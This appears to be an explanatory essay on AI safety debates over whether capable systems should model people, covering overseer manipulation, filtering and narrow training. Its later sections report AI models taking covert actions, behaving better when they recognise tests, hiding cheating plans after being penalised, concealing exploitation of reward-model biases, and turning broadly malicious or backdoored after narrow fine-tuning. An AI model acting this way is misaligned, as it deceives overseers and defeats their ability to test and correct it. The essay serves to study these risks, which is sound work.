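The harm was trivial, since the model could only produce offensive text in a laboratory. But the case supports Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning, because the result of the mistake depended on the information about what people disliked. Reversing the score in a Go program would only make it play to lose.

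### Near misses on human values

Some writers on AI risk use the term "near miss" for an AI that gets human values almost right and produces worse results than if it had learned nothing about them. In the extreme case, a very powerful AI has a perfect description of what people value, but the sign of its goal is reversed, so it tries to create the worst possible world. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone for raw materials, but it would have no reason to torment anyone.

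People sometimes make similar mistakes with each other. In 2016 a technician on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign was asked about a suspicious email and called it "legitimate", which led a colleague to fall for the fraud. The technician later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A correct reply or a meaningless one would have done no harm.

On this view, the risk of a near miss is almost zero if nobody tries to teach AI human values, zero if the teaching succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between. More research on teaching values could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how far the research has already progressed.

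One proposed remedy is to give the first powerful AI only limited tasks and no full description of human values. If people have to label outcomes for it, they can give death and anything worse than death the same "bad" label, so the labels never single out the worst outcomes. GPT-2's raters, by contrast, were instructed to give one type of text especially low ratings.

Critics reply that a reversed sign is disastrous only if nearly everything else works. A system that learned from scratch with a reversed score would usually learn nothing useful, and its developers would switch it off. In an online discussion of the GPT-2 bug, one participant estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that such a system would kill everyone before anyone noticed. Another found the argument fairly convincing but was still inclined to guess about one in 30,000. Both were guessing, without data that could settle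 the matter.

The critics' argument is less reassuring for a system that becomes capable before it is given its goal. GPT-2 could already write fluently when training with the reversed reward began, and developers still commonly train a model on a large body of text before they shape its behaviour with rewards. However, a model that starts to produce nothing but obscenity is easy to notice. A subtler error might go unnoticed for longer, though it would also be less likely to push the model so precisely toward the worst outcome.

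If extinction is the only concern, an AI with almost the right values is no worse than an indifferent one, since an indifferent AI with enough power could also kill everyone. The dispute is about outcomes worse than extinction. Suppose an AI that ignores human values has a 10% chance of causing extinction, while one that learns them has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 0.01% chance of causing something worse. The second AI is the better choice unless the worse outcome is more than 500 times as bad as extinction. People disagree about whether anything could be that bad, and nobody knows the real probabilities.

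### Threats, simulated minds and unplanned agents

If an AI accurately represents what people care about and tries to protect it, a hostile group could demand concessions from the AI by threatening to hurt people. An AI that cared only about puzzles would not respond to such threats. Shah thought this was a poor reason to want an AI that does not care about people. He would rather have an AI that shares people's aims but can be vulnerable to threats than one that does not share those aims at all.

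Another reader answered that an AI could share people's values and still respond badly to threats, so limiting the damage from that mistake would be useful. Shah replied that people would want the AI to consult them before giving up anything important, so an AI that gave in without asking would be failing to do what they wanted. This is a good answer if there is time to ask, but less helpful if the AI has to respond to an attack within seconds.

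Kumar and Garrabrant's point about simulated minds comes from Nick Bostrom, who uses the term "mind crime" for mistreating them. A program that predicts a person in enough detail might feel pain. If so, a system that simulated someone's reactions to thousands of ways of breaking bad news could cause a lot of suffering without anyone outside noticing. Shah expected people to stop this fairly quickly if they otherwise succeeded in making AI safe. That assumes they could recognise which programs were suffering, and there is no agreed test for this.

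Modelling people could create unplanned agents. People make plans, so a system predicting what they will do may have to search for good plans itself, and the part that searches might end up pursuing goals. Kumar and Garrabrant thought modelling people increased this risk only slightly, and Shah was not convinced that it increased the risk at all. Neither of these last two hazards seems strong enough to decide whether a system is safer when it knows little about people.

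### Modelling people and manipulating them

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system with accurate models of people would need few changes to become one that uses those models to manipulate them. A psychological model helps a system guess what mistakes its overseers will make, what loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does.

The commenter who made the confinement claim thought this sounded like magical thinking. The commenter gave the example of a police data scientist who wants to predict which crimes detectives will never solve, so that they can spend their time on the others. The data scientist uses logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted facts about a crime and turns the total into a probability. The resulting formula contains information that would be useful to a criminal, but nobody would cancel the project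 out of fear that the formula itself might try to commit an unsolvable crime.

The example shows that information about people does not by itself make a system dangerous. The formula does not make plans, has no goal that a crime would serve and can only return a number. The example is less reassuring about an AI agent that can plan, send messages and gain something by deceiving its overseers. A good model of people might be one of the few things such an agent still lacked.

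Garrabrant later explained that his main worry was that an overseer would find it hard to tell whether a system was only modelling people or also manipulating them. He thought a system that models people might suddenly start to manipulate them, but this worried him less. An overseer wouldn't have this difficulty with the police formula, because the data scientist can read every weight in it, whereas nobody can read a large neural network in this way.

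### The disagreement about oversight

By 2021 Garrabrant thought the original post had left out his best reason for avoiding human models. In his view, people may only need a line with all the dangerous behaviour on one side and, on the other, enough useful behaviour to get humanity through the period of greatest risk. They may not need to separate all good behaviour from all bad behaviour, which is very hard. He suggested allowing a system to think about things like transistors, scanning technology and quantum computers, but not about people, agents or the wider world.

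The advantage of this line is that overseers might be able to enforce it. Garrabrant guessed that after perhaps twenty years of serious effort, overseers could tell whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system modelling its overseer was doing so honestly or to manipulate them.

Another reader's suggested explanation is that good ways of dealing with people shade gradually into bad ones. An adviser might choose a vivid example to make a point clear, then put the good news first, then leave out an awkward fact, and it is hard to say which step turned the advice into manipulation. Transistor design has no such gradual path, because a system that started studying the chief engineer's psychological weaknesses would clearly no longer be working on transistors.

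Shah agreed that oversight is harder when a system's task is close to manipulation, but he objected that Garrabrant's line would rule out process feedback, which puts information about people into a system. A designer who wants to keep that information out has to judge results alone, and the system might then reach good results by reasoning that nobody would have approved. Shah thought that human oversight of reasoning could make AI much safer, so giving it up would be a serious loss.

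He was also more optimistic about what overseers could achieve. They could train a system on situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, search its neural network for signs of deception, and examine what it would have done in other circumstances. He thought that with enough of this work, a system could know something about its overseers without manipulating them.

Developers can partly avoid this trade-off. An overseer can watch how a system reasons without using the observations to train it, so very little information about the overseer gets into the system. If the overseer sees something alarming, the developers can stop using the system. They lose this advantage if they keep adjusting the system until the overseer sees nothing alarming, because they are then selecting for a system that the overseer approves of.

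Both men conceded some points. Shah said he had first made a stronger claim because he had not appreciated how much human information comes in through process feedback. He became slightly more interested in avoiding it, and he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he still would not have put resources into AI without human models, because he thought approaches with human oversight were at least a hundred times more likely to work.

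Garrabrant withdrew the suggestion that AI without human models was less risky on average. He argued instead that the two approaches fail in different ways, so researchers should study both. They knew less about the risks of avoiding human models, and those risks might turn out to be lower. This is a reasonable case for some research, particularly if most other researchers are working on AI that uses human models, but it gives little guidance to someone who has to choose a design today.

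An audience member raised a problem for Garrabrant's line. A system that didn't know humans exist could still reason about agents in general, meaning anything that pursues goals. It might work out that some agent was probably running it on a computer, and then try tricks that would work against almost any agent. Garrabrant agreed that such reasoning was already frightening, though less so than reasoning about people in particular. Shah thought that anyone who drew such a line should forbid reasoning about agents in general too.

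It may be impossible to forbid a system from reasoning about agents and still keep it useful. A system that solves hard problems has to decide which approach to try next and when to give up, which resembles how an agent manages its own efforts. Garrabrant did not know how much reasoning about agents a powerful system would inevitably develop. If it is a lot, he said, many plans would fail, including those that depend on keeping a system thinking only about physics.

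### Models that recognise a test

In 2019 the audit argument was mostly theoretical. Developers have since found that language models sometimes recognise tests and behave better during them. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to act covertly against their users' and developers' wishes. They taught the models to reason about written rules before acting. Across their tests, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards.

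The improvement is hard to interpret because the models often mentioned, in their written reasoning before acting, that they might be taking a test. The researchers found evidence that suspecting a test made the models take fewer covert actions. Part of the fall to 0.4% may therefore have come from the models getting better at noticing tests.

Anthropic investigated the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in 2025. Its researchers found patterns of activity inside the model associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model behaved badly somewhat more often. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on Apollo's preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had seen no blatant misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's aims without substantial further experiments.

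These findings support Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits. A model can recognise a test of its honesty largely because it has read about AI, experiments and the people who run them. A system trained only on physics might notice that sandbox data differed from real data, but it would have much less reason to link the difference to anyone's approval.

But the findings also support Shah, because the researchers discovered the problem partly by reading the models' reasoning. The models wrote it in ordinary language, which they had learned from people. A system that had never seen human language would not produce reasoning its overseers could read, so they would have to rely on examining its neural network.

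### Looking for people inside a network

Garrabrant's line depends on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He imagined testing whether a system's internal activity shares information with facts about people, and compared this to checking a credit-scoring program for racial bias. In that check, a second program tries to guess each applicant's race from the last layer of the credit scorer's network, and the developers adjust the credit scorer until the guesses fail.

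Such a test would need refining, because people and physics systems both contain information about physics. Another participant suggested counting only the information about people that remains after subtracting physics and other background facts. Garrabrant pointed out that nobody can calculate this amount exactly for a realistic system, and he thought the right concept might not exist yet.

Interpretability has since made some progress on identifying topics. In March 2025 Anthropic traced some of the steps by which one of its models answered questions. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas as a step toward the answer, Austin. But the method gave researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Garrabrant's line also requires overseers to show that a system is never thinking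 about people, which is much harder than showing, as this work did, that a model is sometimes thinking about Texas.

Researchers have also made more progress than he expected in telling honest reasoning from dishonest reasoning. In early 2025 Apollo trained simple detectors on the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The detectors caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers in Apollo's tests, at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. Apollo still considered them inadequate as a defence. Researchers had set up the situations in the tests, often by telling the model to deceive, and a model that deceived without such a setup might show different internal activity.

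In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, similar to the transit example, researchers trained a model to exploit the known biases of the programs that score chatbots' answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. An audit can therefore succeed even against a model that has learned what its judges like, as long as the auditors have some evidence that the model hasn't learned how to manipulate.

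Training on such evidence can make it unreliable. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model which cheated on programming tasks often stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could detect it. When the researchers penalised the first model for these thoughts, it learned to leave them out and often went on cheating. A developer who wants to know whether a system is thinking about its overseers has to keep the detector's results out of its training, even when the detector finds thoughts the developer wants to remove.

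## Building capable systems that know little about people

An overseer could more easily keep a system's reasoning away from people if the system had little information about them. Developers can try to build such a system by letting it learn from playing against itself or exploring a generated world, giving it formal problems that a program can check, removing unwanted material from its training data, or extracting a narrow model from a broad one. How much ability the system loses depends heavily on the subject.

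### Hubinger's STEM AI

Under Hubinger's STEM AI proposal, developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while examining its internal workings to make sure it considers nothing else. He rates this proposal and ten others on two kinds of alignment and two kinds of competitiveness.

A proposal is outer aligned if people would be happy with a model that actually pursued its training objective. Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably is not, because the best possible solver of scientific problems would have goals, such as acquiring resources, that bring it into conflict with people. His argument seems right for a system that gains from solving more problems over time, but less convincing for a theorem prover whose score depends on one problem at a time and on hardware it cannot affect.

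Inner alignment means that training produces a model which pursues that objective. Hubinger hopes that training will stop short of the best possible solver. A model that never considers anything outside its problems may never discover that seizing more computers would help. But it could still create another model without that limit. If asked for a better way to find patterns in data, it might design a learning program that would study people once given data about them. Developers would therefore have to check that the model does not search for ways to achieve goals, or that every such search is limited to the current task. Hubinger expects both checks to be easier if the model does not represent people.

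Training competitiveness is whether a team ahead of its rivals could train AI in this way without losing its lead. Hubinger thought this would depend on whether scientific problems were harder for machine learning than problems in language or robotics. In 2020 he cited progress in theorem proving and protein folding, but he did not know how far it would go.

Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger saw this as one of the main weaknesses of STEM AI, since many of those jobs involve people. But he also thought that purely scientific work, such as curing major diseases, might be worth more than anything else advanced AI could offer.

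The proposal does not specify where the problems would come from, and their source greatly affects what the model learns. Physics textbooks, for example, often include warnings about mistakes that students make. A model trained on thousands of textbooks would learn something about how people misunderstand things, which is close to what an overseer would want to keep from it.

### Self-play and generated worlds

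Self-play needs only the rules of a game and a lot of computing power. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The older version had started by learning from human games. In Go, DeepMind built a stronger program without using that human data.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in *Nature* in January 2024, applied a similar idea to school geometry. A program drew random diagrams and worked out what followed from them, producing about 100 million theorems with proofs. The researchers trained a language model from scratch on these, without any human proofs. The model suggested extra points and lines, and a separate program made the deductions. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program and about 26 for an average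 gold medallist. People supplied the rules of deduction and chose the test problems, but the model's training data contained almost no information about people.

Both systems stayed within one subject. In 2021 DeepMind aimed for broader ability by training agents on about 700,000 different games in simulated worlds. The agents could make some progress in games they hadn't trained on, including hide-and-seek. But the games involved tasks like pushing blocks and chasing other agents, which are far simpler than engineering.

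Generated worlds that contain several agents have another drawback. Each agent does better if it can predict the others, so it may learn to reason about agents in general, which Garrabrant found frightening. Hubinger, discussing a different proposal, worries that agents raised in such a world might learn to cooperate with each other but not with people, much as people might not cooperate well with aliens.

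The method fails when nobody can write an accurate simulation. The rules of Go are complete, so whatever wins in practice also wins in a real game, but a simulator of chemical reactions is approximate. A system that practised in one for long enough could find catalysts that appear to work because of an error in the simulator, and chemists would not discover this until they tested the catalysts in the laboratory. They could correct the simulator with new measurements, which would reveal very little about people.

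### Formal problems and automatic checking

A proof checker gives a system reliable feedback without any human judgement. But early in training, the system almost never finds a proof by chance, so it gets hardly any positive feedback to learn from. It also needs a supply of problems, some easy enough to start on and others hard enough to be worth solving.

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, used human writing to solve both difficulties. It proves statements in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. According to DeepMind's account in *Nature* in November 2025, the researchers first trained its network on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of computer code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. To get enough practice problems, they used a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini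 to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof started the long process of attempting proofs and learning from whether the checker accepted them only after these steps.

AlphaProof therefore has narrow abilities, but it is not confined in the strict sense. It is unclear how much it learned about people. Code and mathematics contain far less about human motives than novels or private messages do, although programmers leave comments for each other and mathematicians explain why they find a result surprising. Since the checker's verdicts depend only on the proof, training did not reward AlphaProof for developing whatever knowledge of people it picked up.

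AlphaGeometry shows that a system can sometimes learn without human writing, but problems are unusually easy to generate in geometry. A random diagram usually has some fairly interesting properties, whereas a random statement about whole numbers is more likely to be false, trivial or useless for proving anything else. The method also needs a formal definition of success, which exists for a theorem or a computer chip's logic but not for an elegant theory or a well-designed experiment.

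### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to build a capable language model that lacks particular knowledge by removing that knowledge from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The experiment used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts as a proxy for dangerous skill, which made it safe to run but limits what it shows.

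Their filter worked in up to two stages. A simple program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. It kept the rest, more than 91% of the documents, without further checks. In the gentler version of the filter, a small language model then read some of the flagged documents and decided which to keep. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training set's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training required, even with the second stage.

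The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on 550 billion tokens each. Always picking the longest answer would get 46% of the original test questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they used a harder version that did not show the alternative answers together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores in other subjects hardly changed.

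This ignorance also lasted. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, they still knew much less about it than models whose knowledge had been suppressed after the main training. The usual explanation is that suppression mostly hides knowledge, so it comes back easily, while a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time.

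When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models still answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Developers who wanted a system to know little about people would therefore also have to restrict the information it receives in use.

Filtering whole documents discards useful text when only a sentence or two is unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, which is closely related. One version left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them, and another replaced them with a blank marker.

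They measured the effect of token filtering by asking how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, it was about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered model. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, at about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or in subjects further from medicine. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging, but even the largest of these models was tiny by commercial standards.

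Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to decline medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. Some researchers had worried that a model must know about a subject to respond to it properly, but that was not true in this case.

### Why people are harder to filter out than medicine

These experiments removed subjects that only a small share of documents discuss. Almost every document, however, reveals something about people, if only what somebody thought worth writing down. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a filter for only discussion of AI and unfriendly non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and it flagged 9.3% of the main training data. A filter for human beliefs, wishes and habits would leave very little of the internet.

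Removing individual tokens would do less damage than removing whole documents. A filter could delete the anecdotes from a physics textbook and leave the equations. But models can learn from the small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's developers tried to train it only on English documents, but it picked up some basic French because a few of those documents quoted French sentences.

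O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but cannot reliably remove general tendencies. Removing toxic writing, for example, has given disappointing results, and some models filtered in this way were easier to provoke into bad behaviour after safety training. Knowledge of people includes both precise facts and general tendencies. A filter could probably remove many of the results of psychology experiments, which are precise facts. The ability to guess that an embarrassed person will change the subject comes from countless stories and conversations, so it would probably be harder to filter out.

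A partial filter might still be worthwhile. Developers could remove writing about how companies test AI models, how reviewers make decisions and how salespeople overcome objections. The resulting model would have an ordinary understanding of people but less specialised knowledge of how to deceive an overseer. Rathi and Radford managed to separate medicine from biology, which suggests this is feasible, though none of these experiments tested it.

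Commercial developers mostly filter training data for reasons other than limiting what a model learns about people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from its training text. Removing the personal data protects individuals' privacy, but a model can still learn a great deal about human nature from the remaining text.

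Even a thorough filter might leave enough hints for a model to infer what is missing. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by further training GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distances and directions between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement revealed much. Afterwards the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, or name a food that people eat there, although the new training data mentioned neither.

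It did this without writing out any reasoning, so an overseer who read its answers would not have seen the inference. In other experiments, models learned that a coin was biased from the results of single tosses, and worked out which function connected pairs of numbers. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability improves as models do. The ability was still unreliable, and the models failed to identify some of the functions.

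The cities are an easy case because GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in training and only had to connect the city with a new name. A model trained entirely on physics would have no such background to connect with its hints. From a large set of engineering problems about doors, chairs and aircraft cabins, it might infer that the users are a little under two metres tall and often sit. Inferring that they are susceptible to flattery would be much harder. The danger from scattered hints is therefore greatest for a general-purpose model with a few subjects removed, and smallest for a system that was never trained on ordinary writing.

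### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

Developers could also train a broad model first and then keep only the part they need. This would be especially useful if some narrow skills are hard to learn without also learning others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an artificial problem to show how that could happen.

Each example in the main experiment was a row of 64 ones and zeros, with four switches in front. Each switch stood for four positions in the row, which the neural network had to learn. If one switch was on, the network had to compute whether that switch's four positions held an odd or even number of ones. If all four were on, it had to do the same for all sixteen positions together.

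The researchers trained 40 networks only on the sixteen-position problem, and none learned it within two billion examples. When they mixed in the four simpler problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the sixteen-position problem, usually within 200 million examples. The number of possible choices may explain why. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 489 trillion ways to choose sixteen. A network that has already solved the four simpler problems only has to combine their answers.

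Pupils similarly learn to add before they learn algebra. If many real skills depend on simpler ones from other subjects, narrow training may fail where broad training succeeds. But Michaud and colleagues call their problem "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong the effect is elsewhere. They point out that developers do not have to train self-driving cars on a broad collection of text. Developers could also add the simpler problems deliberately. A chemistry system may need training in arithmetic and physics, for example, but there is no obvious reason for it to learn about people.

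The researchers also studied pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network. They trained networks on two unrelated families of problems, then tried to keep only the ability to solve one. In many networks, the same neurons contributed to both skills. After the researchers deleted as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training often brought back some of the unwanted one. How entangled the skills were depended largely on the random numbers the network started with.

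They got better results by training the network for longer on the wanted problem while penalising it for every group of connections it used. This removed the connections the wanted skill did not need. The unwanted skill then did not return, no matter how much of the network they deleted.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to specialise in Python code. For a given size and amount of training data, pruning the model and then training it briefly on Python gave better results than training a small model from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. After this further training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons to keep.

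This is discouraging if the goal is to remove knowledge about people. If knowledge of Python is spread throughout the network, knowledge of people probably is too, and a smaller model may know a little less about everything. The researchers did not test what else their pruned language models could do, so their experiments show that pruning can produce a small model that is good at a narrow task, but not that the model is good only at that task.

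### Narrow training can change a general model broadly

Companies more often specialise a general-purpose model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one task. The result may look narrow, but it keeps most of the original model's knowledge. Fine-tuning can also change the model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the task.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. In tests, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also started to give disturbing answers to harmless, unrelated questions. It said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that someone who was tired of her husband hire a killer. On a selected set of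 questions, 20% of its answers were disturbing in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

The insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. Models did not change in the same way when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code with a user explicitly asking for it, for example to teach a computer security class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intention behind the answers matters. A programmer who secretly gives people dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and the model seems to have learned to resemble such a person.

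In a further experiment, the training examples contained only numbers. The researchers had told a model to be evil and asked it to continue number sequences, so the results often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A second model, trained on these sequences, also gave some malicious answers, especially to questions formatted like its training examples.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a more worrying version, in which the number sequences came from a model that had become malicious through training on insecure code. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with known bad associations, but training on the rest could still make another model malicious. An earlier version of that research found that the effect depended on both models starting out as the same model. Developers who want data without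 human influence should therefore be careful about data generated by a language model. A program that follows fixed rules, like the one that drew AlphaGeometry's diagrams, does not pose this problem.

*Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that first reported the effect of insecure code, also showed that the effect can be hard to detect. Some models learned to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular signal. They gave malicious answers to other questions only when the signal was present, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

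*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reviews later work in which the effect appeared only when at least three-quarters of the code examples were insecure. A small amount of further training on good examples noticeably reduced it, even when those examples came from another subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the harm varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which of its later answers would be worst.

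That finding fits the most likely explanation, that general-purpose models already represent different kinds of character. One study in the review found that training on insecure code strengthened a pattern of activity associated with a "toxic persona". A program that only plays Go has no such character to strengthen. A fine-tuned language model therefore lacks one of the main advantages of a narrow system, that a mistake in training should affect only its task.

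### The cost in mathematics

Michaud and colleagues claim that the most competent AI systems in any domain are general ones. Results in mathematics support this claim. In 2024 the specialised systems AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

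A year later, DeepMind entered a version of Gemini that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the human contestants' time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general-purpose model. Since then, general-purpose models have progressed from competition problems to research mathematics.

These results do not measure how much capability is lost through confinement, because the specialised systems had also learned from human writing. AlphaProof was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly code and mathematics, which is about a fiftieth of the 15 trillion that Meta reported for its general-purpose Llama 3 models. Google and OpenAI have not said how much text their winning models used. DeepMind had also given its version of Gemini a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems, so the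 general model also had specialised help. The two competitions had different problems as well.

Formal checking remained useful. Harmonic, a start-up, reported that its Aristotle system had solved five of the six problems from 2025, as many as the general-purpose models, with proofs that Lean had verified. Human experts had to check the other models' proofs. But Aristotle used a language model to plan its proofs informally before formalising them. The strongest formal systems seem to have caught up by learning more from human writing, which makes them less confined.

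A theorem prover that had never read human mathematics would probably be much weaker today, at least outside geometry. Mathematicians have spent centuries finding useful definitions and intermediate results, and a system without access to them would have to discover its own. It might manage this with enough computing power, as AlphaGo Zero rediscovered centuries of Go strategy and then improved on it. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while part of the skill in mathematics is deciding what is worth proving.

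### Proteins and weather

Protein structure prediction is one domain where specialized systems outperform general ones. AlphaFold 2, trained on roughly 170,000 measured structures, won the main international test of structure prediction in 2020 by a wide margin. Many of the best entries in the 2024 round still built on AlphaFold. A general-purpose model can help a biologist use such a program and interpret the results, but it does not replace the program.

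Specialised systems also lead in weather forecasting. DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, learned from four decades of atmospheric records. It was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 measures, which covered different weather variables and forecast lengths. The European forecasting centre that runs the conventional system began using its own AI model routinely in February 2025. These models rely on human knowledge of physics, because scientists use physical equations to turn scattered measurements into the complete atmospheric records that the models learn from.

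In both fields, the information that matters is in measurements. Written accounts of storms don't record the temperature and pressure at every height over the Atlantic for forty years. A general-purpose model could learn from the measurements too, and developers may eventually combine everything in one system, but its knowledge of novels and cookery probably wouldn't improve the forecast much.

Michaud and colleagues ask whether a general-purpose model's intelligence consists of many separate skills or comes from a single general ability. The answer affects how long specialised systems can keep this lead. If the skills are separate, developers should be able to reproduce the few they need in a smaller system, but if they come from a single ability, a narrow system might never be as strong. The success of AlphaFold and GenCast shows that some valuable tasks do not need a general ability, but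 not how many.

### Where ignorance about people is cheap

Developers lose little by keeping information about people out of a system when measurements or fixed rules can supply the training data and an automatic test can check the answers. Go, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting meet both conditions, and controlling a fusion experiment comes close. Developers in these fields would often leave out human writing even if they had no interest in safety, so under a policy that favoured such systems they would mostly continue what they already do.

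Keeping information about people out of a system reduces its capability more in fields where most of what is known comes from human writing. In software, for example, a system could learn to write a correct sorting program from formal specifications, but customers ask for programs in ordinary language and leave out much of what they want. Shah's argument that useful systems need a lot of information from people applies strongly here. Filtering can remove specialised subjects from a coding model without too much loss of capability, but it can't do the same for the model's general understanding of people.

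Developers could automate only some scientific research without letting the system read what scientists write. Predicting whether a molecule will bind to a protein requires data about molecules, and developers could build a STEM AI for this kind of work with methods they already have. Choosing which disease to study, noticing that an old experiment was badly designed or explaining a result to colleagues requires knowledge that researchers have mostly recorded in writing for each other. To build a system that can do this work, developers would have to let it read the scientific literature, including the parts in which scientists argue, exaggerate and try to persuade a reviewer.

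## Using one narrow system for a decisive act

Kumar and Garrabrant asked what anyone would do with a powerful system for science that knew almost nothing about people, if developers built one. Their examples were theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing (building objects by placing individual atoms where a design requires them). They could not see how solving either task would lead to a better future. Giving the system to everyone, or to a chosen few, would not obviously produce a future that those people valued, since the system would contain nothing about their values.

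Somebody would also have to turn each useful task into a precise problem that does not mention people, such as "find a molecule that binds to this protein." "Stop anyone from building a dangerous AI" is not such a problem. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that people must either do this translation themselves or get it from another system that does not model people.

The most direct reading of the steelman is that one narrow system makes a decisive difference. AI safety researchers call this a pivotal act, meaning one use of AI that by itself greatly and lastingly lowers existential risk. Most discussion is about acts that would stop other people from building an AI nobody can control. A cure for cancer would save millions of lives a year, but it wouldn't be pivotal, because a careless developer could still build an uncontrollable AI the next year.

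### Garrabrant's three-part case

In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant made three claims, all of which must be true for the plan to work: an AI can do powerful scientific work without modelling people, such an AI may be safer than one that does model them, and its work could be enough to save the world. He gave the second claim a moderate probability and the third a small one, but no numbers.

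Shah said he was slightly more pessimistic than Garrabrant about each of the three claims. To illustrate with invented numbers, if Garrabrant gave them probabilities of 50%, 50% and 10%, the chance that all three hold would be 2.5%. If Shah gave them 40%, 40% and 7%, it would be 1.1%, less than half of Garrabrant's figure.

The three claims must also be true of the same system. A more powerful system is more likely to be able to save the world, but it is harder to build without human models and harder to keep safe. The next table gives invented figures for three levels of power. Each probability is conditional on the claims to its left being true.

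| System | Works without human models | Is safe | Is enough to save the world | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 90% | 90% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Strong | 60% | 60% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Extremely strong | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% |

Someone who imagined a modest system when judging safety but an extremely strong one when judging usefulness would multiply 90%, 90% and 30% and get 24%, almost seven times the figure for the best real option in the table.

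Garrabrant thought the product was still large enough to deserve a lot of attention. Whether he is right depends largely on how much risk other efforts leave. Suppose the strong system would prevent a catastrophe 3.6% of the time. If the risk is otherwise 90%, the system lowers it by about three percentage points, which may be more than any other plan would. If the risk is otherwise 10%, the system lowers it by about a third of a point. Shah was fairly optimistic about AI safety in general, and he preferred to work on an approach that was likely to succeed and might halve the risk. Halving a 10% risk would lower it by five points.

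These figures overstate the value of research, because research can only make the system somewhat more likely to succeed. Garrabrant replied that few people were working in the area, so additional effort might achieve more there than in a crowded field. Shah suspected the area was neglected because it mattered only in a very particular set of futures.

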